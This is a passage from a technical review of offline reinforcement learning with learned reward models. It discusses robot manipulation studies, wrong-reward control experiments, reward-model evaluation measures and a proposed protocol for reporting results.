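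With ten starting positions per condition, the arm lifted ordinary blocks in 80% of attempts and unfamiliar ones in 50%. It stacked ordinary blocks in 60% of attempts and unfamiliar ones in 40%. It lifted the cloth in 74% of 50 attempts.

A survival instinct is unlikely to explain the result, because the learner had no special correction for offline learning. Its early policies also exploited what Cabi and colleagues call "delusions", cases where the reward model gave high rewards to undesired behaviour. This is direct evidence from a real robot that errors in a learned reward can affect a policy's behaviour. To correct the errors, people sketched rewards for those episodes and retrained, usually two or three times. This correction requires running flawed policies on the robot, which a conservative reward is supposed to make unnecessary.

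Cabi and colleagues report no cloning baseline, so their study can't show how much of the success came from the reward. They did test how much came from the recordings. When they kept the reward model fixed and trained only on the lifting episodes, success at lifting fell from 80% to 0%. Leaving out only the recordings of random movement reduced success with unfamiliar blocks from 50% to 20%.

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, used demonstrations instead of sketches, but their robots were simulated. Their reward model learned to distinguish demonstrations from a much larger set of unlabelled recordings. On a block-sliding task with 189 demonstrations among 8,000 episodes, the resulting policy scored 214. Cloning the demonstrations scored 181, cloning all the episodes 103, and training with the true reward 312. A flat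 reward, 1 for everything in a demonstration and 0 for everything else, scored only 58. The flat reward carries some information because it identifies the demonstrations, but it also gives every success in the unlabelled recordings a reward of 0.

### Offline learning and cloning on real arms

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, compared BC with three offline RL algorithms on a Franka arm. They recorded about 3,000 trajectories with scripted controllers that mostly succeeded, and wrote the reward functions by hand. The table gives the best average score that BC and IQL each achieved across four ways of representing the robot's state and actions. A trajectory's score is the highest reward it reaches, and each average covers 12 attempts.

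| Task | Trajectories | Recordings | BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.924 | 0.904 |
| Slide a lid | 731 | 0.819 | 0.681 | 0.767 |
| Lift the lid | 609 | 0.948 | 0.823 | 0.880 |
| Pick and place | 616 | 0.875 | 0.818 | 0.601 |

IQL did better on two tasks and much worse on the hardest one. The best offline RL result on that task was 0.750, from the model-based MOReL. None of the policies matched the average of its own recordings.

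The gap between the IQL and BC scores reflects the implementation and the choice of representation as well as the reward, even though IQL with zero rewards should turn into BC. On the sliding task, with joint velocities included in the state, IQL led by 0.767 to 0.551 when the policies chose changes in joint position, but BC led by 0.681 to 0.589 when they chose absolute positions. On the lifting task, IQL with absolute positions and joint velocities crashed so violently that Zhou and colleagues recorded its score only as below zero. This happened with a correct reward function, so the caution about trying a negated one is understandable.

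In a more informative test, Zhou and colleagues relabelled the sliding recordings with rewards for other tasks. With the reward for picking and placing, IQL scored 0.810 on that task, against 0.612 for BC trained on the same recordings. With the reward for lifting, IQL scored 0.258, against 0.582 for BC. The reward clearly affected what IQL learned but did not always improve its performance.

*Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023) reports that in a dexterous manipulation competition, behavior cloning with suitable filtering and data augmentation could work better on the real robots than more elaborate offline RL.

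*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, by Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), is the physical study closest to the standard preference-based procedure. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, compares pairs of images in place of a person. As in the standard procedure, they then fit a Bradley-Terry reward model, use it to assign a reward to every recorded transition, and train a policy with IQL. In the physical test, they trained a robot on imperfect recordings to help put on a garment, and they report that its policy outperformed the baselines.

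Their simulated tasks include the same constant-reward control as Shin and colleagues' audit. For opening a drawer, the success rates were:

| Recordings | True reward | Learned reward | Constant reward | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99% | 91% | 19% | 4% |
| Medium | 95% | 85% | 84% | 88% |
| Expert | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The learned reward was essential with random recordings but made no visible difference with the others. Someone who saw only the 99% result on expert recordings might credit the vision-language model with a success that cloning achieves alone. The same mistake could happen with a real robot whose recordings mostly show competent behavior.

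### Weighted cloning and its built-in control

By 2025, some researchers were using learned rewards in a simpler way, to decide how closely a policy should copy each part of the recordings. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied this to folding T-shirts with two real arms. They trained a reward model, also called SARM, on recordings that annotators had divided into subtasks such as flattening and folding. The model uses camera images and joint positions to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1.

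Each training example contains a short chunk of actions, and the learned reward $\hat r_i$ is the change in estimated progress over that chunk. The policy minimises

$$L=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the error in copying chunk $i$ and the weight $w_i$ lies between 0 and 1. Chunks that lose progress get a weight of 0, and those that gain more than a threshold $\kappa$ get 1. In between, the weight rises in a straight line that would reach 0 at two standard deviations below the average gain and 1 at two above. Suppose the average gain is 0.01, the standard deviation 0.02 and $\kappa=0.03$. A chunk that gains 0.02 then gets a weight of $(0.02+0.03)/0.08=0.625$. The standard deviation measures how much progress varies between chunks, not how much reward models disagree, so the rule isn't pessimistic about uncertain rewards.

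If every chunk has the same positive weight, the weights cancel and the loss reduces to ordinary behavior cloning (BC). The unweighted baseline is therefore the constant-reward control. It uses the same recordings, network and training program, so any improvement over it is due to the reward, apart from chance. This is a cleaner comparison than IQL against BC, where the two programs may differ in many other ways.

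Chen and colleagues collected 200 hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned Pi0, a general-purpose robot policy, in four ways. These are the successes after 40,000 training steps, out of 12 attempts each:

| Training | Fold a flat shirt | Fold a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all recordings | 1 | 0 |
| Cloning, only recordings under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weighted by ReWiND, an earlier reward model | 6 | 3 |
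| Weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

The reward made a large difference, but on flat shirts, discarding 90% of the recorded hours by duration alone achieved much of the gain. With so few attempts, SARM's remaining lead of three successes could easily be chance. The results on crumpled shirts are better evidence for the learned reward, because filtering by duration achieved nothing there. A further control could shuffle SARM's weights among the chunks to test whether copying fewer chunks helps regardless of which ones they are.

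The successor study, *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), compares weighted cloning with RL on two other tasks: folding shorts, with 20 hours of demonstrations, and cleaning a whiteboard, with 10. One RL version gives a reward of 1 at the end of every demonstration, and the other uses the learned reward at every step.

| Training on demonstrations | Flat shorts | Crumpled shorts | Whiteboard | Total |
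|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1/12 | 0/12 | 4/20 | 5/44 |
| Weighted cloning | 6/12 | 5/12 | 10/20 | 21/44 |
| RL, same final reward for all | 4/12 | 2/12 | 6/20 | 12/44 |
| RL, learned reward | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 | 21/44 |

RL with the same final reward for every demonstration used no judgement about which demonstrations were better, yet it had seven more successes than cloning, nearly half of the 16 extra successes with the learned reward. The identical reward still provides some information, since discounting it favours finishing sooner. The two RL versions also differ in their training objective, so the other nine successes may not be due only to the learned reward. Both versions use an ensemble of value functions to reduce overestimated values, but neither applies a penalty to the reward itself.

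### Benchmarks of robot reward models

A reward model can also be tested without training a policy. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 vision-language models rate the outcome of 2,831 real-robot episodes from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), then measured how far each model's ratings were, on average, from human-verified ratings. The most accurate model, which they had trained for the purpose, was off by 0.665. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, was off by 0.906.

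RoboReward also tests rewards through policies, and the two kinds of score agree. In three simulated tasks, the accuracy of a reward model had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the policy trained on it. On a real WidowX arm, with 20 attempts per task, the success rates were:

| Reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
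| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

The real-robot correlation rests on only two reward models, and all of these policies learned online, by trying actions and receiving rewards for them. When the reward is inaccurate, an online policy has little to learn from, as with the monkey. An offline policy can still learn from good recordings, so the correlation is probably weaker offline, at least where the recordings show competent behavior.

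The SARM study also scores reward models both directly and through the policies trained with them, and its policies learn from fixed recordings. In the direct test, reward models sort 36 real attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM sorted 35 correctly and ReWiND 27, and SARM also produced the better folding policies. Again, the study compared only two models through policies. In the SARM2 study, the study's own model beat a fine-tuned version of Robometer, a general-purpose reward model, on both measures, but the policies gathered new attempts between rounds of training.

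Direct scores can mislead if they come only from successful demonstrations. SARM is trained partly on "rewound" video, which shows the robot losing progress. Without this video, the error on held-out demonstrations fell slightly, from 0.009 to 0.008, but the model sorted only 30 of the 36 attempts correctly because it scored failures too high. The same concern applies to OpenGVL, a leaderboard that, according to Lee and colleagues, scores 14 models on successful demonstrations from six tasks. It checks whether the predicted values follow the order of the video. A model that only counted frames would do very well, so a high score alone is not evidence that the model would help a policy.

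RoboReward creates examples of failure from videos of successful attempts, either by cutting a video short or by pairing it with an instruction that the robot did not carry out. Without these examples in its training data, the smaller of Lee and colleagues' two models had an average error of 1.450 instead of 0.845.

### Recordings that all succeed

People who teleoperate robots to collect training data mostly keep the successful episodes. Lee and colleagues gave the top rating to every episode they took from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations, because all were successful. Zhou and colleagues expect real-world datasets to come mainly from safe, competent controllers, since random movement can damage the hardware. Such datasets would resemble the expert recordings from simulation, for which wrong rewards did little harm.

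Li and colleagues' theory implies that the robot datasets could have a positive data bias, though this is an inference that none of these robot studies tested. If every recording ends with a folded shirt, and a policy can stay within the data only by following a recording to its end, a sufficiently pessimistic learner should fold the shirt whatever reward it is given. Safety stops could add a length bias. Cabi and colleagues' episodes lasted 20 seconds unless they were stopped early for safety, so dangerous episodes were shorter.

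However, this bias isn't guaranteed even when every recording ends in success. An operator may drop a sleeve and pick it up again before finishing. A learner that can join pieces of recordings could repeat the drop and the recovery forever without leaving the situations and actions in the data. Suppose the reward is the gain in progress, which adds up to 1 over a complete fold. If this reward is negated, finishing the fold totals −1 while each loop totals 0, so the robot would keep dropping the sleeve and picking it up.

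Ordinary behavior cloning folded none of the crumpled shirts despite 200 hours of demonstrations. This doesn't rule out a positive bias, because small errors can lead a cloned policy into states the demonstrations don't cover. Testing the idea would require training a pessimistic, value-based learner on such demonstrations, once with constant rewards and once with negated rewards, and checking whether it still folds the shirt.

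## What a policy's score says about the reward model

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and reporting how well the policy does. Write $\mathcal D$ for the recordings and $\mathcal A$ for the offline RL algorithm with all its settings. The score of a learned reward $\hat r$ is then

$$S(\hat r)=J\big(\mathcal A(\mathcal D,\hat r);\,r\big)$$

where $r$ is the true reward. The score depends on the recordings and the algorithm as well as on the reward model. It can measure the quality of the reward model only if, for those recordings and that algorithm, changing the reward changes the score.

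On hopper-medium, ATAC scored 84.8 with the true reward and 94.0 with a reward of zero everywhere. Given only that an ATAC policy scored 94 on this dataset, we should guess that it was trained with the zero reward. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC scored 101.5 with the true reward and at most 77.2 with a wrong one, so a score of 94 on that dataset would be good evidence of an informative reward.

A low score is ambiguous too, because a weak learner can fail with any reward, as AWR did on the expert data. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. If two learned rewards lead to clearly different scores with the same recordings, algorithm and settings, the reward must affect the score in that setup. If the scores are equal, the rewards may be equally good, or the score may not depend on the reward. Distinguishing these cases requires a control run with a wrong reward.

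### How much room a dataset leaves for the reward

Li and colleagues recommend training every offline RL algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate what it gains by maximising the reward from what it gains by staying within the data. They also turn the wrong-reward scores into an estimate of how strongly a dataset favours good behaviour:

$$\text{estimated positive bias}=\frac{\hat J^\star}{\max\{\hat J^\star-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}},J_{\text{neg}}),\,0\}}$$

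Here $\hat J^\star$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other three terms are the true returns of policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards. The formula gives 1 if the worst of these policies has a return of zero, and infinity if that policy's return reaches $\hat J^\star$, as it did for ATAC on hopper-expert and walker2d-expert.

ATAC's lowest wrong-reward score on hopper-medium was 91.5. If the best possible normalised score is 100, the shortfall is 8.5, and the ratio of the best score to the shortfall is $100/8.5$, or about 11.8. On hopper-medium-replay, the lowest score was 48.1, so the ratio is $100/51.9$, or about 1.9.

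The bias estimate doesn't include the score with the true reward, so it can't show whether a correct reward would have helped. On halfcheetah-random, ATAC scored 2.2 with every reward, so its score on this dataset is useless for comparing reward models, even though the estimated bias is 1.02, almost the lowest possible.

The usable range, defined here as the true-reward score minus the best wrong-reward score, fills this gap. It is an illustration, not an established measure, and it differs from Shin and colleagues' degradation percentage mainly in leaving out the untrained policy. The table gives both numbers for the five algorithms that Li and colleagues tested.

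| Algorithm | hopper-medium: bias | hopper-medium: range | medium-replay: bias | medium-replay: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 11.8 | −9.2 | 1.9 | 24.3 |
| PSPI | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 54.5 |
| IQL | 2.1 | −5.6 | 1.0 | 44.5 |
| CQL | 1.6 | −4.0 | 1.0 | 72.1 |
| DT | 2.7 | −1.1 | 2.5 | 15.2 |

On hopper-medium, each of the five algorithms has a range of less than two points. Many papers have reported preference-learning results on D4RL's locomotion data, but a result on hopper-medium gives almost no information about the reward model, whichever of these algorithms produced it. The bias estimate would not have revealed this for CQL, because its value of 1.6 looks harmless.

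The large ranges for IQL and CQL on medium-replay need a correction. A range is meaningful only if all the runs used the same rows of data, and only the wrong-reward runs left out the recorded falls. If the true-reward run leaves them out too, IQL's range drops from 44.5 to −10.4 and CQL's from 72.1 to −3.2, while ATAC's and PSPI's hardly change.

With a positive range, one can express a learned reward's score as a share of it:

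$$\text{share}=\frac{S(\hat r)-S_{\text{best wrong}}}{S_{\text{true}}-S_{\text{best wrong}}}$$

A score of 90 with ATAC on medium-replay would give a share of 53%. Noise in any of the scores affects the share, and a small range magnifies it. Taking the best of three wrong rewards also makes the range slightly too small on average, because the best of three noisy scores is likely to be high by chance. That seems the right direction for the error, since it makes it harder to claim that a reward model has learned something.

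### Datasets that need a reward

Choi and colleagues built their Meta-World and DeepMind Control datasets so that training on them with wrong rewards would fail. Some earlier datasets had the same aim, but their evaluations used 100 comparisons or fewer.

They then used the new datasets to test their own method, listwise reward estimation (LiRE). Each question is still which of two segments is better, but the questions are arranged so that the answers produce a ranked list. To place a new segment, the program compares it with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Placing a segment among seven others takes three comparisons if there are no ties. A hundred comparisons rank about 47 segments, and the ranking implies over 1,000 pairs for training the reward model. A hundred independent questions would cover 200 segments but produce only 100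 pairs.

LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\hat P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{\hat R(\sigma_1)}{\hat R(\sigma_1)+\hat R(\sigma_2)}$$

with all rewards kept positive. To express a preference of 73%, the usual formula puts one segment ahead by 1, wherever the two lie on the scale. The new one needs a ratio of 2.7, so a segment worth 1 loses to one worth 2.7, and a segment worth 10 loses to one worth 27. This widens the gaps among the best segments. The comparisons now also constrain the additive constant, and leave the overall scale open instead.

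With 500 comparisons on button-press-topdown, LiRE raised IQL's success rate to 67.20%, from 9.60% with the standard reward model. In the paper's appendix, the wrong-reward controls for this dataset scored 12.07% with zeros, 13.00% with random rewards and 0% with negated ones. So even with 500 answers from a labeller that never errs, the standard model was no more useful to IQL than zeros. The next table compares the scores in the same way for all eight datasets made from training histories. All scores are success rates in percent.

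| Task | True | Best wrong | Standard | LiRE | Standard's share | LiRE's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 67.2 | −5% | 72% |
| Same, with a wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 79.1 | −3% | 142% |
| Box-close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 51.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Dial-turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 50.2 | 79.1 | 58% | 106% |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 0.4 | 79.8 | 77.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 49.1 | 0% | 45% |
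| Drawer-open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 97% | 99% |
| Lever-pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 95.7 | 51% | 97% |

On sweep-into, zero rewards do as well as the standard model, so its 24.8% isn't evidence of even modest progress. Similarly, on humanoid-walk, a DeepMind Control task, LiRE's return of 104 is 41% of the true reward's 251, but random rewards already earn 65. LiRE therefore covers only 21% of the range between the random-reward and true-reward returns.

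The control also helps explain LiRE's gain. On the button task, ranked lists with the usual formula reached 12.9%, again the same level as training with zero rewards. The new formula reached 36.9% without lists and 67.2% with them. When Choi and colleagues trained the reward models for 5,000 passes instead of 300, lists reached 68.3% with the usual formula and 77.3% with the new one. Much of the new formula's advantage on this task may therefore come from faster fitting. None of these gains comes from pessimism, since LiRE simply averages three reward models.

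### When a learned reward beats the true one

On the button task with a wall, the policy trained on LiRE's learned reward scores 79.13%, well above the 56.27% for the policy trained on the true reward. The preference labels clearly mattered, because no policy trained on a wrong reward scored above 1.7%. But a program used the true reward to generate the comparisons LiRE learned from, so LiRE's reward can't contain more information about the task than the true reward does.

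There are two likely explanations. First, Meta-World's reward is hand-written to guide the policy, while the score counts successes, so the behaviour that collects the most reward need not succeed most often. Second, the shape of the reward affects the exponential weights that IQL gives to recorded actions. Stretching the rewards at the top of the scale makes IQL concentrate on the best actions, much as changing its settings would. Choi and colleagues took their IQL settings from locomotion tasks, and those settings may not have suited the true reward here. Running IQL on a stretched version of the true reward would test the second explanation.

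The true-reward score is therefore a reference point, and a policy trained on a learned reward can exceed it. A policy's score measures how useful a reward is to one algorithm with certain settings, which can differ from how faithfully the reward represents what the labeller wants. Reaching 142% of the true-reward score doesn't mean that the reward model is more accurate than the true reward, and a result of 70% could come from an accurate reward whose scale suits the algorithm poorly.

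Choi and colleagues also collected 200 human comparisons for each of several methods on a newly recorded version of the button task. Training with the standard reward model gave 38% success, and training with LiRE gave 90.67%. The wrong-reward controls don't cover these recordings, so it is unclear whether a wrong reward would also have reached 38%. The gap between the methods is still good evidence that the reward mattered, although one of the authors judged all the comparisons.

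### Label noise on D4RL

Missing controls matter most when the finding is that something made no difference. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, present a method, SARA, that is meant to tolerate labelling mistakes. It pools all the preferred segments, trains a network to represent them as a single vector that differs from the vector for the rejected segments, and rewards the robot for behaviour whose own vector points in a similar direction. They trained IQL on six D4RL datasets after flipping 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the human labels, and compared SARA with the Preference Transformer (PT), among others. They also measured how well each learned reward correlated with the true reward over the recorded transitions. These are the results on walker2d-medium-expert:

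| Labels flipped | PT score | PT correlation | SARA score | SARA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 109.7 | 0.50 | 108.4 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 109.9 | 0.33 | 108.7 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 109.4 | 0.11 | 108.4 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 93.7 | −0.14 | 109.0 | 0.51 |

PT's correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.11 without any visible effect on its policy. The policy scored 93.7 even with a reward that was slightly negatively correlated with the true one. Li and colleagues got a score of 106.2 from IQL on the same dataset with all rewards set to zero, though they used different code and settings. A method that needs no reward is robust to any amount of label noise, so the steady scores in this table are weak evidence that SARA's reward model is robust, and the correlations are better evidence.

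At the highest noise level, a random 40% of the yes-or-no labels are wrong, so each label carries about 0.03 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a reliable label. The datasets have between 100 and 500 labelled pairs, so even the largest can contribute only about 15 bits. A run with 50% of labels flipped, which would carry no information, would have shown how much of each score came from sources other than the labels.

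On kitchen-mixed, with no labels flipped, the correlation with the true reward was 0.01 for PT's reward and 0.06 for SARA's. Yet the policies trained on these rewards scored 53.3 and 50.5, close to the 54.0 achieved with the true reward. Either the recordings make the reward unimportant here, or correlation is a poor measure of a reward's usefulness on this task. A run with a wrong reward could have settled which explanation is right, but the main results don't include one.

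Rajaram and colleagues note that a higher score doesn't always come with a higher correlation. On hopper-medium-expert with clean labels, PT scored 89.6 with a correlation of −0.09, and SARA scored 80.5 with a correlation of 0.55. They suggest that Bradley-Terry rewards may be especially useful on data with many expert recordings. But the spreads over eight training runs were 28 for PT and 48 for SARA, so the nine-point gap could easily be chance. Across all 24 combinations of dataset and noise level, SARA beat PT in 16, and a signed-rank test gives $p=0.0065$. The test treats the four noise levels of each dataset as separate evidence, although they share the same recordings, so the real significance is probably lower. Rajaram and colleagues list their use of only D4RL as a limitation.

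Practice in the field varies a good deal, as this comparison with some of the other preference-learning studies shows.

| Study | Simulated recordings | Offline algorithm | Wrong-reward control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | D4RL and new tasks | Mostly AWR | Zero and average reward |
| Choi and colleagues | New Meta-World and Control Suite data | IQL | Zero, random and negated, except on human-labelled data |
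| Venkataraman and colleagues | Random, medium and expert data | IQL | Constant reward |
| Yang and colleagues | New Meta-World data, D4RL, Atari | IQL | Zero, random and negated, on seven Meta-World tasks |
| Rajaram and colleagues | D4RL | IQL | None in the main results |

Most entries on this list use IQL, so the field knows fairly little about how learned rewards perform with the provably pessimistic algorithms, which worked best with wrong rewards.

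### Measuring the reward model directly

The policy's score is an indirect measure of the reward model. Three measures that examine the reward model itself are in use or available, but each can mislead.

Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly. Computing it requires neither a policy nor the true reward, so it also works with human labels. Its weakness is that it counts all pairs equally. Suppose 5% of the recordings show the arm pressing a button and the rest show different failures. Reward model A ranks the failures perfectly but puts every press at the bottom. Only 9.5% of random pairs contain exactly one press, so A is right on 90.5% of them. Reward model B puts every press at the top and ranks the rest at random, so its accuracy is about 55%. Yet a robot trained with B learns to press the button, while one trained with A learns the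 failure that A ranks highest.

Reporting accuracy separately for pairs that include the best behaviour would expose A. Labelling mistakes also limit accuracy. Rajaram and colleagues cite a 25% disagreement rate between labellers. If two labellers err independently and equally often, each is wrong 15% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would agree with either of them only 85% of the time.

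Computing a learned reward's correlation with the true reward requires knowing the true reward, so it is mostly confined to simulation. A low correlation can also be harmless. Suppose an arm earns a true reward of 0, 0, 0 and 1 over four steps that end in a press, and a learned reward gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 for progress. The correlation is −1, but the two rewards differ only by potential-based shaping. Each step adds the increase in some measure of progress, and the final step subtracts the accumulated sum. Without discounting, this does not change the ranking of policies. Li and colleagues therefore list shaped rewards among those that cannot mislead a pessimistic learner.

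A learned reward can correlate highly with the true reward and still contain a serious error. If it equals the true reward except on a random 1% of transitions, where it is three standard deviations too high, the correlation is still 0.96, but a policy that can return to those transitions repeatedly will do so. The data used to measure the correlation also matter. Choi and colleagues plot estimated against true rewards for the segments on which they trained the reward models. LiRE's estimates follow the true rewards more closely, but the plots don't cover the rest of the recordings, where IQL also uses the estimates.

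Reward distances try to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) first converts each reward to a standard form,

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws from chosen distributions of states and actions. This removes both shaping terms and added constants. The distance is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard forms. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale factor, and 1 for exact opposites.

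EPIC handles the four-step example correctly, but it can miss changes that matter for robots that can fall. Subtracting a constant from every step can make falling the better choice for a hopper, yet the EPIC distance between the original and lowered rewards is 0. EPIC also evaluates the reward on random combinations of states and actions, most of which are not in the recorded data. A model-free learner never uses the reward model on those unrecorded combinations, so two rewards that lead to identical training can be far apart. Those values do matter for a model-based learner, so the distance is probably more informative in that case.

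None of these can replace the trained policy, but they fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is reassuring. Lee and colleagues found that accurate reward models led to better policies, but they trained those policies online.

### Two objections

The policy's score is the right number for choosing between two finished systems on one task, because users want a robot that folds the shirt, whatever made it succeed. But a preference-learning paper usually also claims that its way of learning rewards will help other people with other recordings. If setting every reward to zero would have worked as well, that claim fails and the money spent on labels was wasted. Whether the reward model contributed also matters as soon as someone wants the robot to do something unlike most of its recordings, because then only the reward can specify that behavior.

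The other objection to the remedy is that datasets on which a wrong reward lowers the policy's score may be unlike any that robotics laboratories have. Choi and colleagues recorded their training histories from an online learner that already had the true reward, which defeats the purpose of learning one. Their mixed datasets are even less like real data. Of 600 trajectories, 50 show an expert doing the task, 50 show the expert with the objects and goals elsewhere, 100 show an expert at a different task, 200 are random, and in the last 200 the expert and a random policy each choose about half of the actions. Real collections consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a method that gains a lot on the artificial data may gain nothing on them.

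This criticism is fair when such a benchmark is used to predict how much reward learning will help in practice. It is less damaging when the aim is to find out which of two reward models is better, because that requires data on which a better reward can make a difference. Both kinds of dataset are needed, and they support different claims. As a compromise, a laboratory could do what Shin and colleagues did with the cart and pole and train policies for two different preferences on the same demonstrations, for example fast folding and gentle folding. This would avoid the need to record hours of aimless motion.

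### A protocol for reporting results

The following would let readers judge what a score says about a reward model, pessimistic or not.

1. Fix the recordings, the offline algorithm and its settings before comparing rewards. Use the same rows in every run, including those in which a robot falls, and put all rewards on the same scale. Choi and colleagues rescale learned, true and wrong rewards alike to run from 0 to 1. On tasks where episodes can end early, state how the zero point was chosen.
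2. Train policies with the true reward, the learned reward, and zero, random and negated rewards, and add behaviour cloning. If episodes can end early, include a positive constant as well.
3. Train one more policy on a reward model fitted to shuffled labels. This keeps the network, the ensemble and the scale of its outputs, and removes only the preferences. It is probably the most informative control of all, and it costs no new labels.
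4. To test a pessimistic reward, repeat the learned-reward and shuffled-label runs with the penalty switched off and at two or three strengths. If the penalty helps equally with shuffled labels, it works by favouring common behaviour and not by correcting the reward.
5. Use enough training runs. With a spread of 20 points, which is common in Rajaram and colleagues' results, eight runs per method leave a standard error of 10 points on the difference between two methods. Detecting a 10-point difference with any confidence would take more than 30 runs each.
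6. Report every score with its spread, then the usable range and the learned reward's share of it. If the range could be zero, don't rank reward models on that dataset. Present the score as a result for the whole system.
7. Repeat the main comparison with a second algorithm, preferably one with proven pessimism such as ATAC or PSPI, and with several numbers of comparisons.
8. Give the held-out accuracy, with a separate figure for pairs that include the best recorded behaviour. In simulation, add the correlation with the true reward over all the recordings.

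The controls are practical to run in simulation. A run took Li and colleagues about five and a half hours on one rented machine. Ten runs each with the true, learned, zero, random, negated and shuffled-label rewards, plus ten of behaviour cloning, would take about 16 days on one machine, or a day and a half on eleven. On a physical robot the negated reward may be dangerous, but a laboratory can still run the constant-reward and shuffled-label controls at low speed, with someone ready to press the stop button.
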